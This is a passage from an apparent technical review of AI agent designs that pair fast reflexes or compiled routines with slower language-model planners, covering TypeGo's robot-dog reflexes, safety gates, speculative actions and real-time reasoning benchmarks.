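| Weber and Taneja | database questions | 14–56% of tokens | a small model can decline to use a routine |
| Jaber and Jaber | sorting support tickets | 84% of cost | a comparison with the wording of earlier inputs |
| El Yadouni and Li | requesting money through the payment app Venmo | 68% of calls to other software | the routine escalates if no recorded path fits |

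The systems can't be ranked by their savings, which are reported in different units. Most are savings in money rather than reaction time. SkillCache tasks still took more than 100 seconds on average after compilation, while a program from Jaber and Jaber can answer in about 0.3 ms once it is in memory. Coverage also limits the gains. *Activity Frames* (2026), which replays routines recorded from a computer screen, reports savings of up to 99% for each step the system can guard, but the median share of such steps was only 41.5%.

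Compiling a routine also takes resources, which only repeated use can recover. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, compiled routines for apps and websites. Nine of their 20 recorded attempts failed, and the successful ones broke even after 2 to 16 uses. Weber and Taneja needed between 7 and 53 uses to break even, depending on the model they replaced. At one use a month, 53 uses take more than four years. Moving the bill from the small model to a habit also saves little time, 153 ms a month on Chen's figures, or less than two seconds a year.

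### Errors on tasks that almost match

A system that reuses plans has to decide whether a new task is the same as an old one. Zhang and colleagues normally require identical keywords. When they also accepted keywords that were only 60% similar, the share of financial questions that reused a plan rose from 46% to 64%. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77%, or about one more wrong answer for every two additional reuses.

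Weber and Taneja measured how often their system accepted a question and then answered it wrongly. It accepted 39 of 40 ordinary rephrasings of known questions and got one of those 39 wrong, or 2.6%. One request was about support tickets in the product category, but the model filled in "product-category" where the database had "product". The query ran without an error and returned 0 instead of the correct 19. The researchers also wrote 80 questions near the limits of what the routines could handle. The system accepted 50 of these and got 13 of those 50 wrong, or 26%. In 9 of the 13, it had picked the right routine but given it a wrong value.

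Their main safety gate could not have caught 11 of those 13 errors at any setting. It compares the sequence of tool calls with a reference and checks the type of value in each call, but ignores the value itself. Such a gate can't detect that a payment was $600 instead of $60, or that it went to a stranger.

Adding routines can also make an existing one less safe. In a further test, the researchers increased the number of routines from 5 to 30. When there were at least 20 and one of them resembled the question, the system wrongly accepted 18.8% of questions that no routine could answer. Neither condition caused errors by itself. An assistant that keeps adding routines will eventually meet both conditions, and a routine that was safe when the compiler made it may later handle requests meant for the language model.

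Some systems put a check directly before the action. In *Get Experience from Practice*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose AgentRR ("record and replay"), which gives each stored routine its own check functions. These test whether the steps are in a permitted order, the preconditions hold, the values match the user's request, and limits such as the number of repetitions are respected. Their example of a forbidden step is a payment that the user has not confirmed. *Beyond Training* (2025) describes a version for mobile devices that verifies each stored action before replaying it and, if verification fails, lets the agent plan the remaining steps. Unlike a drift monitor, these inline checks examine the current action.

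El Yadouni and Li's money-request routine shows such caution in practice. They built it from two of three recorded runs and tested it on the third, for each of the three combinations. It succeeded in two tests. In the other, the recipient was not in the app's friend list, and neither source run had looked in the phone's contacts, so the routine escalated without requesting any money. Three runs are very few, and the rules that extracted the name and amount were written by hand for this one task. El Yadouni and Li also did not test how accurately a router would choose which requests to send to the routine, even though its last step moves money.

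### The case for fixed routines

A language model can also make mistakes on a bill, and they may differ from month to month. Weber and Taneja asked four models 42 questions, three times each. Depending on the model, all three answers were identical for only 11 to 26 of the questions. In a separate test, their compiled system handled 456 requests five times each, and for each request it chose the same routine and values all five times. This consistency makes testing far more informative, since a fixed routine that passes a test today will behave the same way tomorrow on the same input. But an undetected error will also recur every time.

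Fixed routines can also be more accurate. Ming and colleagues ran six compiled programs and the corresponding agents on the same 180 inputs. The programs succeeded 178 times and the agents 157 times, but one calendar program accounts for 16 of the 21 additional successes. All six programs had already passed a test on their source tasks, so the result provides little evidence about untested programs.

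A person can read a state machine and test every part of it. A bill routine with six states and five possible events has 30 combinations, few enough to test them all, whereas nobody can list everything a language model might do with an invoice. The amounts and account numbers in the slots are still unlimited, so they need their own rules. A small program is also easier to restrict. Jaber and Jaber run theirs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to files or the network. A program that needs tools must call them through a single function, which limits the number of calls.

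Some of this is possible without removing the model. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts, in milliseconds, compact state machines from recordings of agents and uses them to predict failures and stop bad runs early. A household could use such a machine to monitor the model as it pays the bill.

If the household does want a habit, the routine should check before each payment that the account number matches the last one a person approved and that the amount falls within the range of earlier bills. Both checks are quick lookups. If either fails, the routine should pass the payment to the language model or a person. An electricity bill is usually due in days, so there is plenty of time for that.

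## Robots that act before their planner has finished

In TypeGo, software for controlling robots, reflexes come from rules that the user writes in plain language, not from the agent's past behaviour as compiled habits do. *TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) describes an early version that runs on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. This version also has a fast model that starts the robot moving on a new task while slower models are still planning it.

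TypeGo runs four loops at the same time.

| Loop | How often it runs | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexes | 100 times a second | react to sensor readings with fixed functions |
| Action streamer | whenever it has to plan a step | turn the current subtask into skills such as walking or turning |
| Task decomposer | every 2 seconds | split the task into subtasks and revise them |
| Scheduler | every 2 seconds | start, pause and stop tasks |

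While the dog carries out one step, the streamer plans further steps and stores up to three in a queue. A step can have a condition, such as that the apple must be visible before the dog approaches it, and TypeGo checks the condition when the step is due. A wrong guess in the queue therefore wastes some tokens but doesn't necessarily move the robot.

### From a sentence to a reflex

A user might want the dog to step back half a metre whenever something comes within 0.2 m of its front. Before the dog uses this rule, a language model compiles it into two Python functions, one for the condition and one for the action. They might look like this, with invented names:

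```python
def condition(obs):
    return obs.front_distance < 0.2

def action(robot):
    robot.move_back(0.5)
```

TypeGo evaluates the condition 100 times a second and runs the action when it is true. The next evaluation comes at most about 10 ms after an obstacle appears in the sensor data.

The rest of the reaction takes longer than the evaluation. A robot dog walking towards a wall at 1 m/s covers the last 0.2 m in 200 ms. If the evaluation uses 10 ms, 190 ms remain to read the sensor, communicate over the network, interrupt the walk and stop. The prototype runs on a laptop connected to the dog over Wi-Fi, where delays vary, so the dog may not always stop in time.

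### What a reflex interrupts

A firing reflex outranks every task. It pauses any task using hardware it needs, such as the legs, and resumes the task when it finishes. If two reflexes conflict, a fixed priority decides between them. Reflexes outrank tasks because they can respond faster than the scheduler, which examines the scene only every two seconds. In that time, a dog walking at 1 m/s covers 2 m.

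For ordinary tasks, what happens after an interruption depends on who or what caused it.

| New activity | What it can interrupt | What happens to the interrupted task |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | any task using the same hardware | resumes afterwards |
| Task the scheduler starts, such as greeting a passer-by | user tasks and idle behaviour | resumes afterwards |
| New instruction from the user | all running tasks | stops for good, unless the user asks for it to resume |
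| Idle behaviour | nothing | – |

Chen and colleagues chose this scheme because a priority number determines which task runs but not whether the interrupted task should resume. If someone tells the dog to sit, it shouldn't resume its patrol a minute later, but if it has to avoid a chair while searching for a ball, it should then continue the search.

Automatic resumption can also return the dog to the situation that triggered the reflex. If a person stays in its path, the dog steps back half a metre, walks up to the person again and repeats the cycle. The reflex can't break this loop because it checks only the distance ahead. The task decomposer could break it, since it reads the history of actions every two seconds, but the tests did not cover this case, as their obstacle triggered the reflex only once.

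### Ten trials per task

The tests compared TypeGo with a step-by-step planner, which gets one action at a time from the model, and a one-shot planner, which gets a complete plan at the start and follows it blindly. All three used GPT-5.4 for planning and had the same skills.

| | TypeGo | Step-by-step | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn around and face the person | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Step back, turn left twice, nod three times | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
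| Go to the hallway, and report failure because the path is blocked | 8/10 | 7/10 | 0/10 |
| Find a chair in the hallway and photograph it | 6/10 | 6/10 | 9/10 |
| Look for a ball and bark at it, or return and sit | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
| Time to first action | 0.87 s | 1.46 s | 3.27 s |
| Wait between steps | 0.62 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| Tokens, relative to TypeGo | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

TypeGo took about 25% less total time than the step-by-step planner but was hardly more successful, succeeding in 44 of 50 trials compared with 42. It also used about three times as many tokens. The one-shot planner failed every time at the blocked path because it could not detect the obstacle.

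Keeping to its plan also helped it with the chair. The plan was to go to the hallway first and then search, while the other two planners stopped to inspect chairs they could already see. With only ten trials each, a gap as large as nine against six would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The explanation is still plausible, because a planner that chooses its next step from what is in view can easily choose the nearest chair.

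A person tested the dog's reflex by suddenly stepping in front of it during the ball task. The ball task alone took 34.76 seconds on average and the avoidance move 0.50 seconds. Together they took 35.31 seconds, which leaves 0.05 seconds for switching between them. But runs varied by more than two seconds, so with ten runs of each kind the difference is uncertain by about one second. The result fits a switching time of zero just as well as one of half a second. These times also don't show how soon the dog began to move back after the person appeared, which matters more for safety.

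When the user told the robot dog to stop, look left and resume, switching took 1.42 seconds, including 1.20 seconds for the streamer to plan new steps for the resumed task. If switching after a reflex really takes only 0.05 seconds, the streamer has no time to replan, and the dog may continue with steps planned before the reflex moved it.

### A first move that may not fit the plan

TypeGo shortens the time to first action with a separate fast path that deliberately bypasses the planner. When a task begins, a smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, immediately chooses one skill, and the robot dog carries it out while GPT-5.4 works on the plan. This first action matches the later plan in only about 60% of cases.

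The 0.87 seconds therefore make TypeGo look faster than it is at starting the right thing. Suppose that, after a mismatch, the planned first action comes as late as the step-by-step planner's, at 1.46 seconds. The average time to a first action that fits the plan is then

$$0.6 \times 0.87 + 0.4 \times 1.46 \approx 1.11 \text{ s}$$

This is 24% faster than the step-by-step planner, compared with the reported 40%, and doesn't count any time needed to undo the wrong move. But a mismatch may not be a mistake, since many tasks can begin in more than one way. TypeGo also succeeded in all 20 trials with explicit commands, so any mismatches in those trials didn't stop it from completing the task.

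A wrong first move is harmless if it affects nobody and the robot can easily reverse it, as with a nod or a slow turn in an empty room. Walking towards a staircase is not harmless, nor is speaking aloud, because the robot can't take back what it has said. Standing up is doubtful, since it is one of the few skills that TypeGo can't interrupt once they have begun. Even a harmless move can make a task such as "turn left twice" fail, because one extra turn gives the wrong result.

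*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for software agents. An agent may run a step on a guess only if the step has no side effects, if redoing it correctly would overwrite the first result, or if the system can hold back the effect until it has confirmed the guess. A step that immediately triggers a motor meets none of these conditions and "must not be speculated", however much time it would save. The rule seems excessive for TypeGo's nod, which it would forbid, but it is right for a robot moving near a staircase.

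Other systems guess about as accurately as TypeGo but wait for confirmation before committing to an action. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast model to predict an agent's next action and prepare the steps that would follow. The system keeps this work only if the slow model chooses the same action. Up to 55% of the predictions were correct, and running time fell by up to 20%. In the paper's mathematical model, with one guess per step, the time saved on a long task is at most a fraction *p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of correct guesses. At 55% that limit is 35%, even if guessing takes no time. The first action comes no sooner, because the slow model still has to choose it. TypeGo's fast path gets the robot moving earlier only because nothing confirms the move.

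In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a small model looks up information immediately but holds the first action that would change anything until a large model has reviewed it. In simulated customer service for a shop, the system solved 87.7% of the tasks, compared with 88.6% for the large model alone and 80.4% for the small model alone. It took little more than half as long as the large model. Wang and colleagues also adapted code released by Ye and colleagues, which ran guessed actions in the live system without restricting them to lookups. The adapted version solved 48.5% of the tasks. Unconfirmed changes to the shop's records are a plausible cause, but Wang and colleagues did not investigate further.

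A robot has fewer actions that only gather information. The Go2's camera faces forward, so the dog has to turn its whole body to look behind it. TypeGo could still restrict the fast path to a short list of gestures, such as a nod. The user would see a response within a second, the only benefit the fast path provided in every case, and the dog would start walking only once it had a plan.

### Verified skills, unverified reflexes

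Several features of TypeGo limit the harm a wrong move can do. Developers write and verify every skill, and the planning models can't alter how a skill works, so the fast model may choose the wrong skill but can't create a new way of walking. Two tasks can't control the legs at once. Most skills also stop within a bounded time after an interruption, although Chen and colleagues give no figure.

These limits are weaker for reflexes, because a language model writes the functions. The action can use only verified skills, but the model sets the threshold, direction and distance. Chen and colleagues describe no review, simulation or other check of the compiled functions before the dog uses them.

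If the sensor reports centimetres but the model treats the readings as metres, the example rule fires only when the obstacle is 2 mm away. If a failed sensor returns zero, the rule fires constantly, and because it outranks every task, the dog might keep stepping back whatever its user tells it to do. Even when compiled correctly, the rule checks only the space in front of the dog, so it could send the dog backwards into a toddler.

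Such errors are common in a related kind of compilation. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model turn written company policies into rules that block forbidden actions by a software agent. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 36.7% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13.2% for a shop because they could not have worked. A much larger model also produced defective rules, including 6 of 91 candidates that referred to information the relevant tool did not provide. These percentages don't carry over to robot reflexes, which are often simpler, but they make it hard to justify using a compiled rule without testing it.

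Other robot projects do test. *OpenGo* (2026) describes a system for the same Go2 robot in which a language model writes new skills. Each skill has to pass a code review and a simulation before the dog may use it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, use a language model to turn an industrial safety standard into a stopping rule. Engineers verify the result, the procedure aborts if the definition is inconsistent, and no language model takes part while the robot is running. The robot may continue only while its distance *d* from a person satisfies

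$$d \ge v_{\max} T_{\text{stop}} + 1.5\, d_{\text{brake}}$$

where *v*<sub>max</sub> is the highest speed at which the two can approach each other, *T*<sub>stop</sub> is the time from sensing to the stop signal, and *d*<sub>brake</sub> is the braking distance.

Suppose the dog and a person walk towards each other at 1 m/s each, the signal takes 100 ms and the dog needs 0.1 m to brake. The rule then requires a distance of 0.35 m, so a reflex that triggers at 0.2 m is too late to meet it. A user who writes "0.2 m" has probably not done this calculation, but a compiler could do it and warn the user.

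*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) distinguishes validators, which check a model's output before use, from filters, which change an unsafe action as the robot carries it out, and from monitors, which hand control to a fallback when a limit is near. A validator suits the compiled functions because it checks them before the dog acts and so adds no delay to the reflex. However, it can't detect a person who is behind the dog when the reflex later runs. The dog has to check for that just before it moves, using a condition like the "guards" in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), which must hold before a specific action can proceed. For the example reflex, the guard would be free space behind the dog, which a rear distance sensor could detect in milliseconds.

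### A reflex that a language model corrects

In TypeGo, only another reflex can override an active reflex. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a language model correct the fast layer while it acts. The paper's agent rescues objects from simulated fires, floods and storms. Fixed rules choose a target, usually a nearby one, and the agent sets off immediately. Meanwhile a language model, called the reflector, compares the choice with the latest view of the scene and either approves the action or names a better target. In one example, it redirects the agent to a handbag worth five points rather than a hairbrush worth one point at almost the same distance.

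Many simulators stop the clock while a model thinks, which hides the cost of slow answers. Zheng and colleagues instead advance the simulation by

$$F = \lceil t_{\text{inf}} \times 30 \rceil$$

frames, where *t*<sub>inf</sub> is the thinking time in seconds and the simulator runs at 30 frames per second. A four-second decision costs 120 frames, out of at most 1,500 in a fire or flood. Their main measure is the value rate, the value of the rescued objects divided by the value of all target objects. A damaged object counts half and a destroyed one nothing.

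| Agent | Delay before acting | Actions per run | Value rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules alone | 0.00 s | 26 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 s | 11 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 s | 9 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.83 s | 5 | 0.11 |
| Fixed rules with reflector | 0.00 s | 27 | 0.37 |
| Stored plans without reflector | 0.40 s | 20 | 0.40 |
| Stored plans with reflector | 0.38 s | 25 | 0.44 |

GPT-5 averaged 0.48 across the three hazards with the clock stopped, more than twice its score with the clock running. With the clock running, the older and weaker GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-5 because it answered sooner. In one fire, GPT-5 also lost time going back and forth because it kept changing its target.

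In the last two rows, a language model writes an ordered list of targets in advance, and the agent works through it until the scene has changed too much. Adding the reflector raised the value rate by only 0.04 with these plans, compared with 0.18 with the fixed rules, because the reflector has less to correct when the fast layer makes better choices.

Zheng and colleagues compare their best result, 0.44, with 0.25 for GPT-3.5, the best of the ordinary language-model agents. This comparison overstates the benefit of the design, because their reflector is a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on expert examples. After training on 1,000 such examples, GPT-3.5 reached 0.35 without any reflex. The fixed rules with the reflector score only 0.02 higher than that, and the full system 0.09 higher. The simulation also makes an ordinary agent stand still while it thinks, although a real robot could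 often keep walking.

The reflector runs as a concurrent check, and the table of delays does not include its thinking time. If it takes as long as GPT-3.5 did as an agent, a correction arrives about 77 frames after the scene it is based on. That is usually soon enough to correct a choice between a handbag and a hairbrush, since the agent has only walked a little way in the wrong direction. It would be far too late for TypeGo's obstacle reflex, which has about 200 ms to respond at walking speed. A reflector could still be useful in TypeGo between reflex firings. For instance, it could detect that the dog has backed away from the same person three times and have the scheduler choose another route.

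## Tests of fast and slow reasoning when the world does not wait

The reflector raised the score of Zheng and colleagues' rescue agent, but their test did not compare a paired fast and slow language model with either model alone. Wen and colleagues made that comparison in 2025. Two experiments from late 2026 add to it. One measures how much worse the strongest models do when the clock keeps running while they reason, and the other trains a single small model to manage its own time.

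### A fast thread that reads an unfinished plan

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that keep moving while a model thinks. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it steers a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it makes soup with a scripted partner. If the model has no action ready when the next step is due, the game applies a default one, such as keeping the snake moving straight ahead.

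The gym measures time in tokens, so the results don't depend on server speed. The gym advances one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens, from 32,000 at the most lenient setting to 4,000 at the strictest.

The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning and chooses one action per step. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons for as long as it needs and then produces a sequence of actions. AgileThinker, the combined design, runs both models in parallel threads:

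1. The planning thread takes a snapshot of the game and reasons about it, often for several steps.
2. Towards the end of each step, the reactive thread receives the current state of the game and whatever the planning thread has written so far, even if the text stops in mid-argument.
3. The reactive thread chooses one action before the step ends.

The reactive thread's prompt includes the snapshot's age and describes the plan as a reference, not an instruction. The planner can therefore guide the reactive thread but cannot block its actions, and the reactive thread may act on an idea that the planner is about to reject.

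One game of Snake shows the benefit. V3 alone went for the nearest apple and trapped the snake three steps later. R1 alone identified the trap, but its reasoning was about a position the snake had already left. In AgileThinker, the reactive thread used R1's reasoning about the trap to turn towards a safer apple.

### When two threads beat one

Scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the three games. With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as difficulty rose from easy to hard, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. Wen and colleagues then kept the difficulty at medium and varied the time pressure.

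| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The split helps most in the middle of this range. At 8,000 tokens, AgileThinker scores almost twice as high as the better single agent. With plenty of time, the planner alone does slightly better than AgileThinker, and clearly better in Snake (0.96 against 0.83). With very little time, the fast model alone can do better, as V3 did in Snake at 4,000 tokens (0.48 against 0.42). With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, the fast mode alone also scored higher on average than AgileThinker on hard games at 4,000 tokens (0.42 against 0.39).

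When Wen and colleagues cut R1 off at 4,000 tokens, its average score was 0.01, mostly because it had not yet chosen an action. R1 did much better in Freeway when it wrote a program to play the game, because a short search finds a safe crossing. On hard Freeway, the program scored 0.53 and AgileThinker scored 0.51. In Snake, which has no such simple solution, the programs never scored above 0.24.

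These games are slower than "real-time" suggests. In a test with actual clock time, one step lasted six minutes. AgileThinker kept its lead, scoring 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked, against 0.24, 0.37 and 0.57 for V3. But its reactive thread worked best with about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per step, which takes one and a half to four minutes at the measured speed. In a household assistant, that would be slow even for the planning layer. The experiment supports dividing work between a quick and a thorough model when the world changes faster than the thorough one can finish, but it doesn't test an agent layer that has to answer within a second.

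The design also needs access to the planner's raw reasoning, which the large American providers did not offer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reactive thread could read only finished plans. On medium Freeway at 4,000 tokens, the combination scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 and 0.05 for its two parts alone. At 16,000 tokens it scored 0.70, the same as the planner alone.

### Three clocks for the same task

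DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are old models by now, so a stronger model might not need a partner. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tested 12 recent models on 50 tasks, of which 30 take place on simulated websites and 20 in games. One web task is to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. The models receive one screenshot per second, and Tang and colleagues use three clocks:

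- The Wall Clock lets the world run for as long as the model actually takes to answer.
- The Paused Clock stops the world until the answer arrives.
- The Token Clock charges a fixed amount of time for each token, however fast the server is.

On the Token Clock, an action that took *n* tokens to generate comes into effect after

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{Bf}$$

seconds, where *B* is the number of tokens per screenshot and *f* the number of screenshots per second. The main tests use *B* = 64 and *f* = 1. A model that generates 640 tokens before it clicks therefore acts 640/64 = 10 seconds after the screenshot, while a bare command of 32 tokens takes half a second.

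The benchmark's version of the board game Gomoku also limits each move to ten seconds. In one Wall Clock game, Gemini 3.8 Flash used 1,501 tokens on its first move, repeatedly checking coordinates. The answer took 12.52 seconds and missed the limit.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the models tested on the Wall Clock, completing 44% of the tasks in its best run and 36% in every one of its three runs. Tang and colleagues did not test it on the other clocks, but the success rates of two models they did test there fell by more than half when time passed as the models worked.

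| Model and reasoning effort | Paused Clock | Token Clock | Wall Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

High reasoning effort helped both models when the environment paused while they reasoned, but hurt them when it kept running. Not every model followed this pattern, since Kimi K3's score on the Token Clock rose from 24% to 36% with more reasoning. These results come from single runs in which each task counts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little.

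The table also separates two causes of delay. Gemini at low effort lost only 6 points on the Token Clock, where generating tokens takes time, but another 26 on the Wall Clock, which includes network delays and the time to process each screenshot. Faster servers might recover much of those 26 points without changing the agent's design. Claude at high effort lost 40 points on the Token Clock alone, so it would need to generate fewer tokens before acting, or generate them much faster than 64 a second.

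### Speed without competence

Speed alone was not enough to do well. Jev 1.13, a "decision model" that picks from a list of options rather than writing text, was the only model to answer in under one second on average, at 0.469 seconds. It completed only 8% of the tasks in all three runs.

That figure slightly understates Jev's performance. Jev can't read screenshots, so Tang and colleagues ran it only on the web tasks, using text descriptions of each page. The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if the 20 games count as failures. On the 30 web tasks alone, Jev succeeded in all three runs on 4, or 13%, which is still poor for the fastest model in the test.

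Tang and colleagues also had 27 people attempt the tasks, with five people on each task. They succeeded in 72.0% of their attempts at games, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action. On the web tasks, people succeeded in only 7.3% of attempts, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra, even though they could read the instructions beforehand for as long as they liked. Across all 50 tasks, people succeeded about 33% of the time, less often than the best agent. The benchmark's low scores are therefore partly due to web tasks that most people can't finish in time either.

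An AI judge assigned a main cause to 2,326 failures on the Wall Clock. It attributed 19% to thinking for too long, 13% to acting when the agent should have waited or waiting when it should have acted, and 9% to missing a change in the scene. The models without adjustable reasoning, including Jev, almost never thought for too long, but 26% of their failures came from acting or waiting at the wrong moment. A fast layer built from such a model would meet its deadlines but still make many bad decisions.

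### A slow teacher between games

Realtime-Bench tests only single models. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast model with a slow one and tests them on a separate benchmark with nearly the same name, RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six kinds of game. The reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol outperformed Jev in five of the six kinds when the games were paused. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per answer and scored 1.51 out of 100, while Jev scored 13.51.

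Pan and colleagues then used the slow model as a teacher, only between games. It analyzes Jev's failures, tries alternatives from saved positions with the game paused or slowed, and drafts short instructions, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. Jev tests the drafts at full speed. A new version of the instructions replaces the old one only if it scores higher on separate validation tasks. After two rounds, Jev's score rose to 24.19, with gains in all six kinds of game.

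Without practice, instructions that the teacher wrote from recorded failures left the score at 13.08 after one round, while a round with both kinds of practice raised it to 19.35. The need for practice makes the method hard to transfer to a house, where nobody can reload a saved position after a mistake such as closing a garage door on a bicycle. Pan and colleagues also warn that a fast model may repeat a harmful instruction many times before a person intervenes.

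### The stale-state problem

A model that reasons while the world changes can reach a correct conclusion about a situation that no longer exists. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, call this the stale-state problem. Pan and colleagues measure it as "action age", the time between an observation and the moment the resulting action takes effect. In one of their Snake games, turning left was safe when the model observed the board. The model took 824 milliseconds to answer, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By then the snake was one square further down, where turning left led into a deadly obstacle.

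AgileThinker only partly solves this problem. Its reactive thread always has the current state, but its planning thread keeps reasoning about the old snapshot. Schneider and colleagues instead insert each new observation into the model's context while it is still reasoning, so the model can revise its decision before it acts.

Another method is to predict what will happen during the delay. In *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026), a planner searches through possible moves while a fast policy keeps playing. The planner first simulates the moves the fast policy will make during the search, then looks for the best action from the resulting position. This works only if the simulation is accurate, and here it was perfect because the planner had the game's own rules.

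Fresh observations also help only if the model uses them. In one Realtime-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to close bookings for cancelled cruises. After it closed them, an order update reopened one. The model received the new screen six seconds later, waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving the cancelled cruise open for booking.

### One small model trained against the clock

Schneider and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to play Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game similar to Freeway. Their method, real-time reasoning training, adds three changes to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards:

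- The game keeps running during training while the model reasons.
- New observations enter the model's context in the middle of its reasoning.
- Training starts with 1,600 tokens per game step and shortens this in stages to the target.

They added these changes one at a time in Snake. The table shows the share of the possible reward the model earned with 200, 100 or 50 tokens per step, on the kinds of task it had trained on and on a new kind.

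| Training | Familiar, 200 | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 50 | New, 200 | New, 100 | New, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps running | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual time pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

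Letting the game run during training brought the largest gain. Fresh observations helped a lot at 200 tokens per step but little at 50, perhaps because such a short step leaves little reasoning to revise. Gradual time pressure made the biggest difference at 100 tokens.

Schneider and colleagues also built a version of AgileThinker from the same small model, trained in games that waited for each move. On new tasks in both games, averaged over all time limits, the single model trained under time pressure earned 83% of the possible reward, and AgileThinker earned 18%. A model trained more simply, by being forced to act at a fixed token limit, earned 61%.

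The failure analysis suggests why a fixed limit is not enough. On the new Frogger task at 50 tokens per step, the model with the fixed limit always acted in time but made a fatal move in 76% of games. The model trained in games that waited lost every game because a car hit it while it was still thinking. With the full method, the model won 69% of games, lost 19% by thinking for too long, and lost 12% by making a wrong move.

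### Can training replace the split?

AgileThinker's poor result in this comparison is not conclusive. Wen and colleagues had tested it with 4,000 to 32,000 tokens per step, while Schneider and colleagues allowed 50 to 400. A reactive thread that works best with thousands of tokens has almost no room to read a plan and respond to it in 50 tokens. Its models had also never been trained under time pressure, and Schneider and colleagues would have made the comparison fairer by training both threads that way.

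Muppidi and colleagues trained part of a split system, though without language models. They kept the fast policy and the planner fixed and trained a small gate to decide at each point whether to react at once or let the planner work for two, three or four game frames. The gate takes far less time to run than the planner, so it adds hardly any delay. It beat the best fixed planning time by 10% in Pac-Man, 11% in Snake and 65% in Tetris. In Pac-Man, the system reacted at once when a ghost was close and planned for longer when ghosts were far away. Training under time pressure can therefore improve a split system, as well as offering an alternative to one.

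Splitting an assistant is currently easier for builders than training a model to act in real time. The split needs two existing models and a prompt, whereas real-time training needs control over a model's weights and a simulator that can slow down time, and many builders have neither. The evidence that two threads help comes from models that had never trained against a clock. Much of the advantage may disappear if providers start to train their models that way, but so far the evidence that it would comes from one small model in two simple games.

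Training also seems unlikely to replace the reflex layer. At 64 tokens per second, even the strictest setting in Schneider and colleagues' tests allows about 0.8 seconds per step, while the garage door's 50-millisecond limit leaves time for only three tokens. At most, a single well-trained model might replace the agent and planning layers.

But merging those two layers would remove a place where a designer could put a check. In a single model, the same reasoning would have to choose an action and find fault with it. AgileThinker doesn't have an independent check either, since its planner can't block a move, but a designer could add one between its two threads for actions that can wait.

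### Collisions that cost only points

None of the game experiments treats a collision as worse than a loss of score. In Wen and colleagues' Freeway, being hit by a car sends the player back to the start, and the score depends only on how many steps the crossing takes. A player that is hit twice and then crosses on step 45 scores 0.62, while one that waits safely at the roadside for all 100 steps scores 0. In their Snake game, dying takes one apple off the score, so a snake that eats ten and crashes scores higher than one that eats eight and survives. Pan and colleagues count the furthest progress in each game, whatever happens afterwards.

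These rules are fine for comparing players, but they reward risks that nobody would accept from a machine near people. They also affect what a trained model learns. In Schneider and colleagues' basic Frogger task, a frog earns nothing whether it is hit by a car or never sets out, so training gives it no reason to stay on the kerb when the traffic looks dangerous. Their best method still lost 31% of the new Frogger games at the highest time pressure. A large penalty for collisions could change the ranking of the designs, because an agent that stops when it is unsure would lose less. None of the experiments includes a safety check, so they also provide no miss rate for one.

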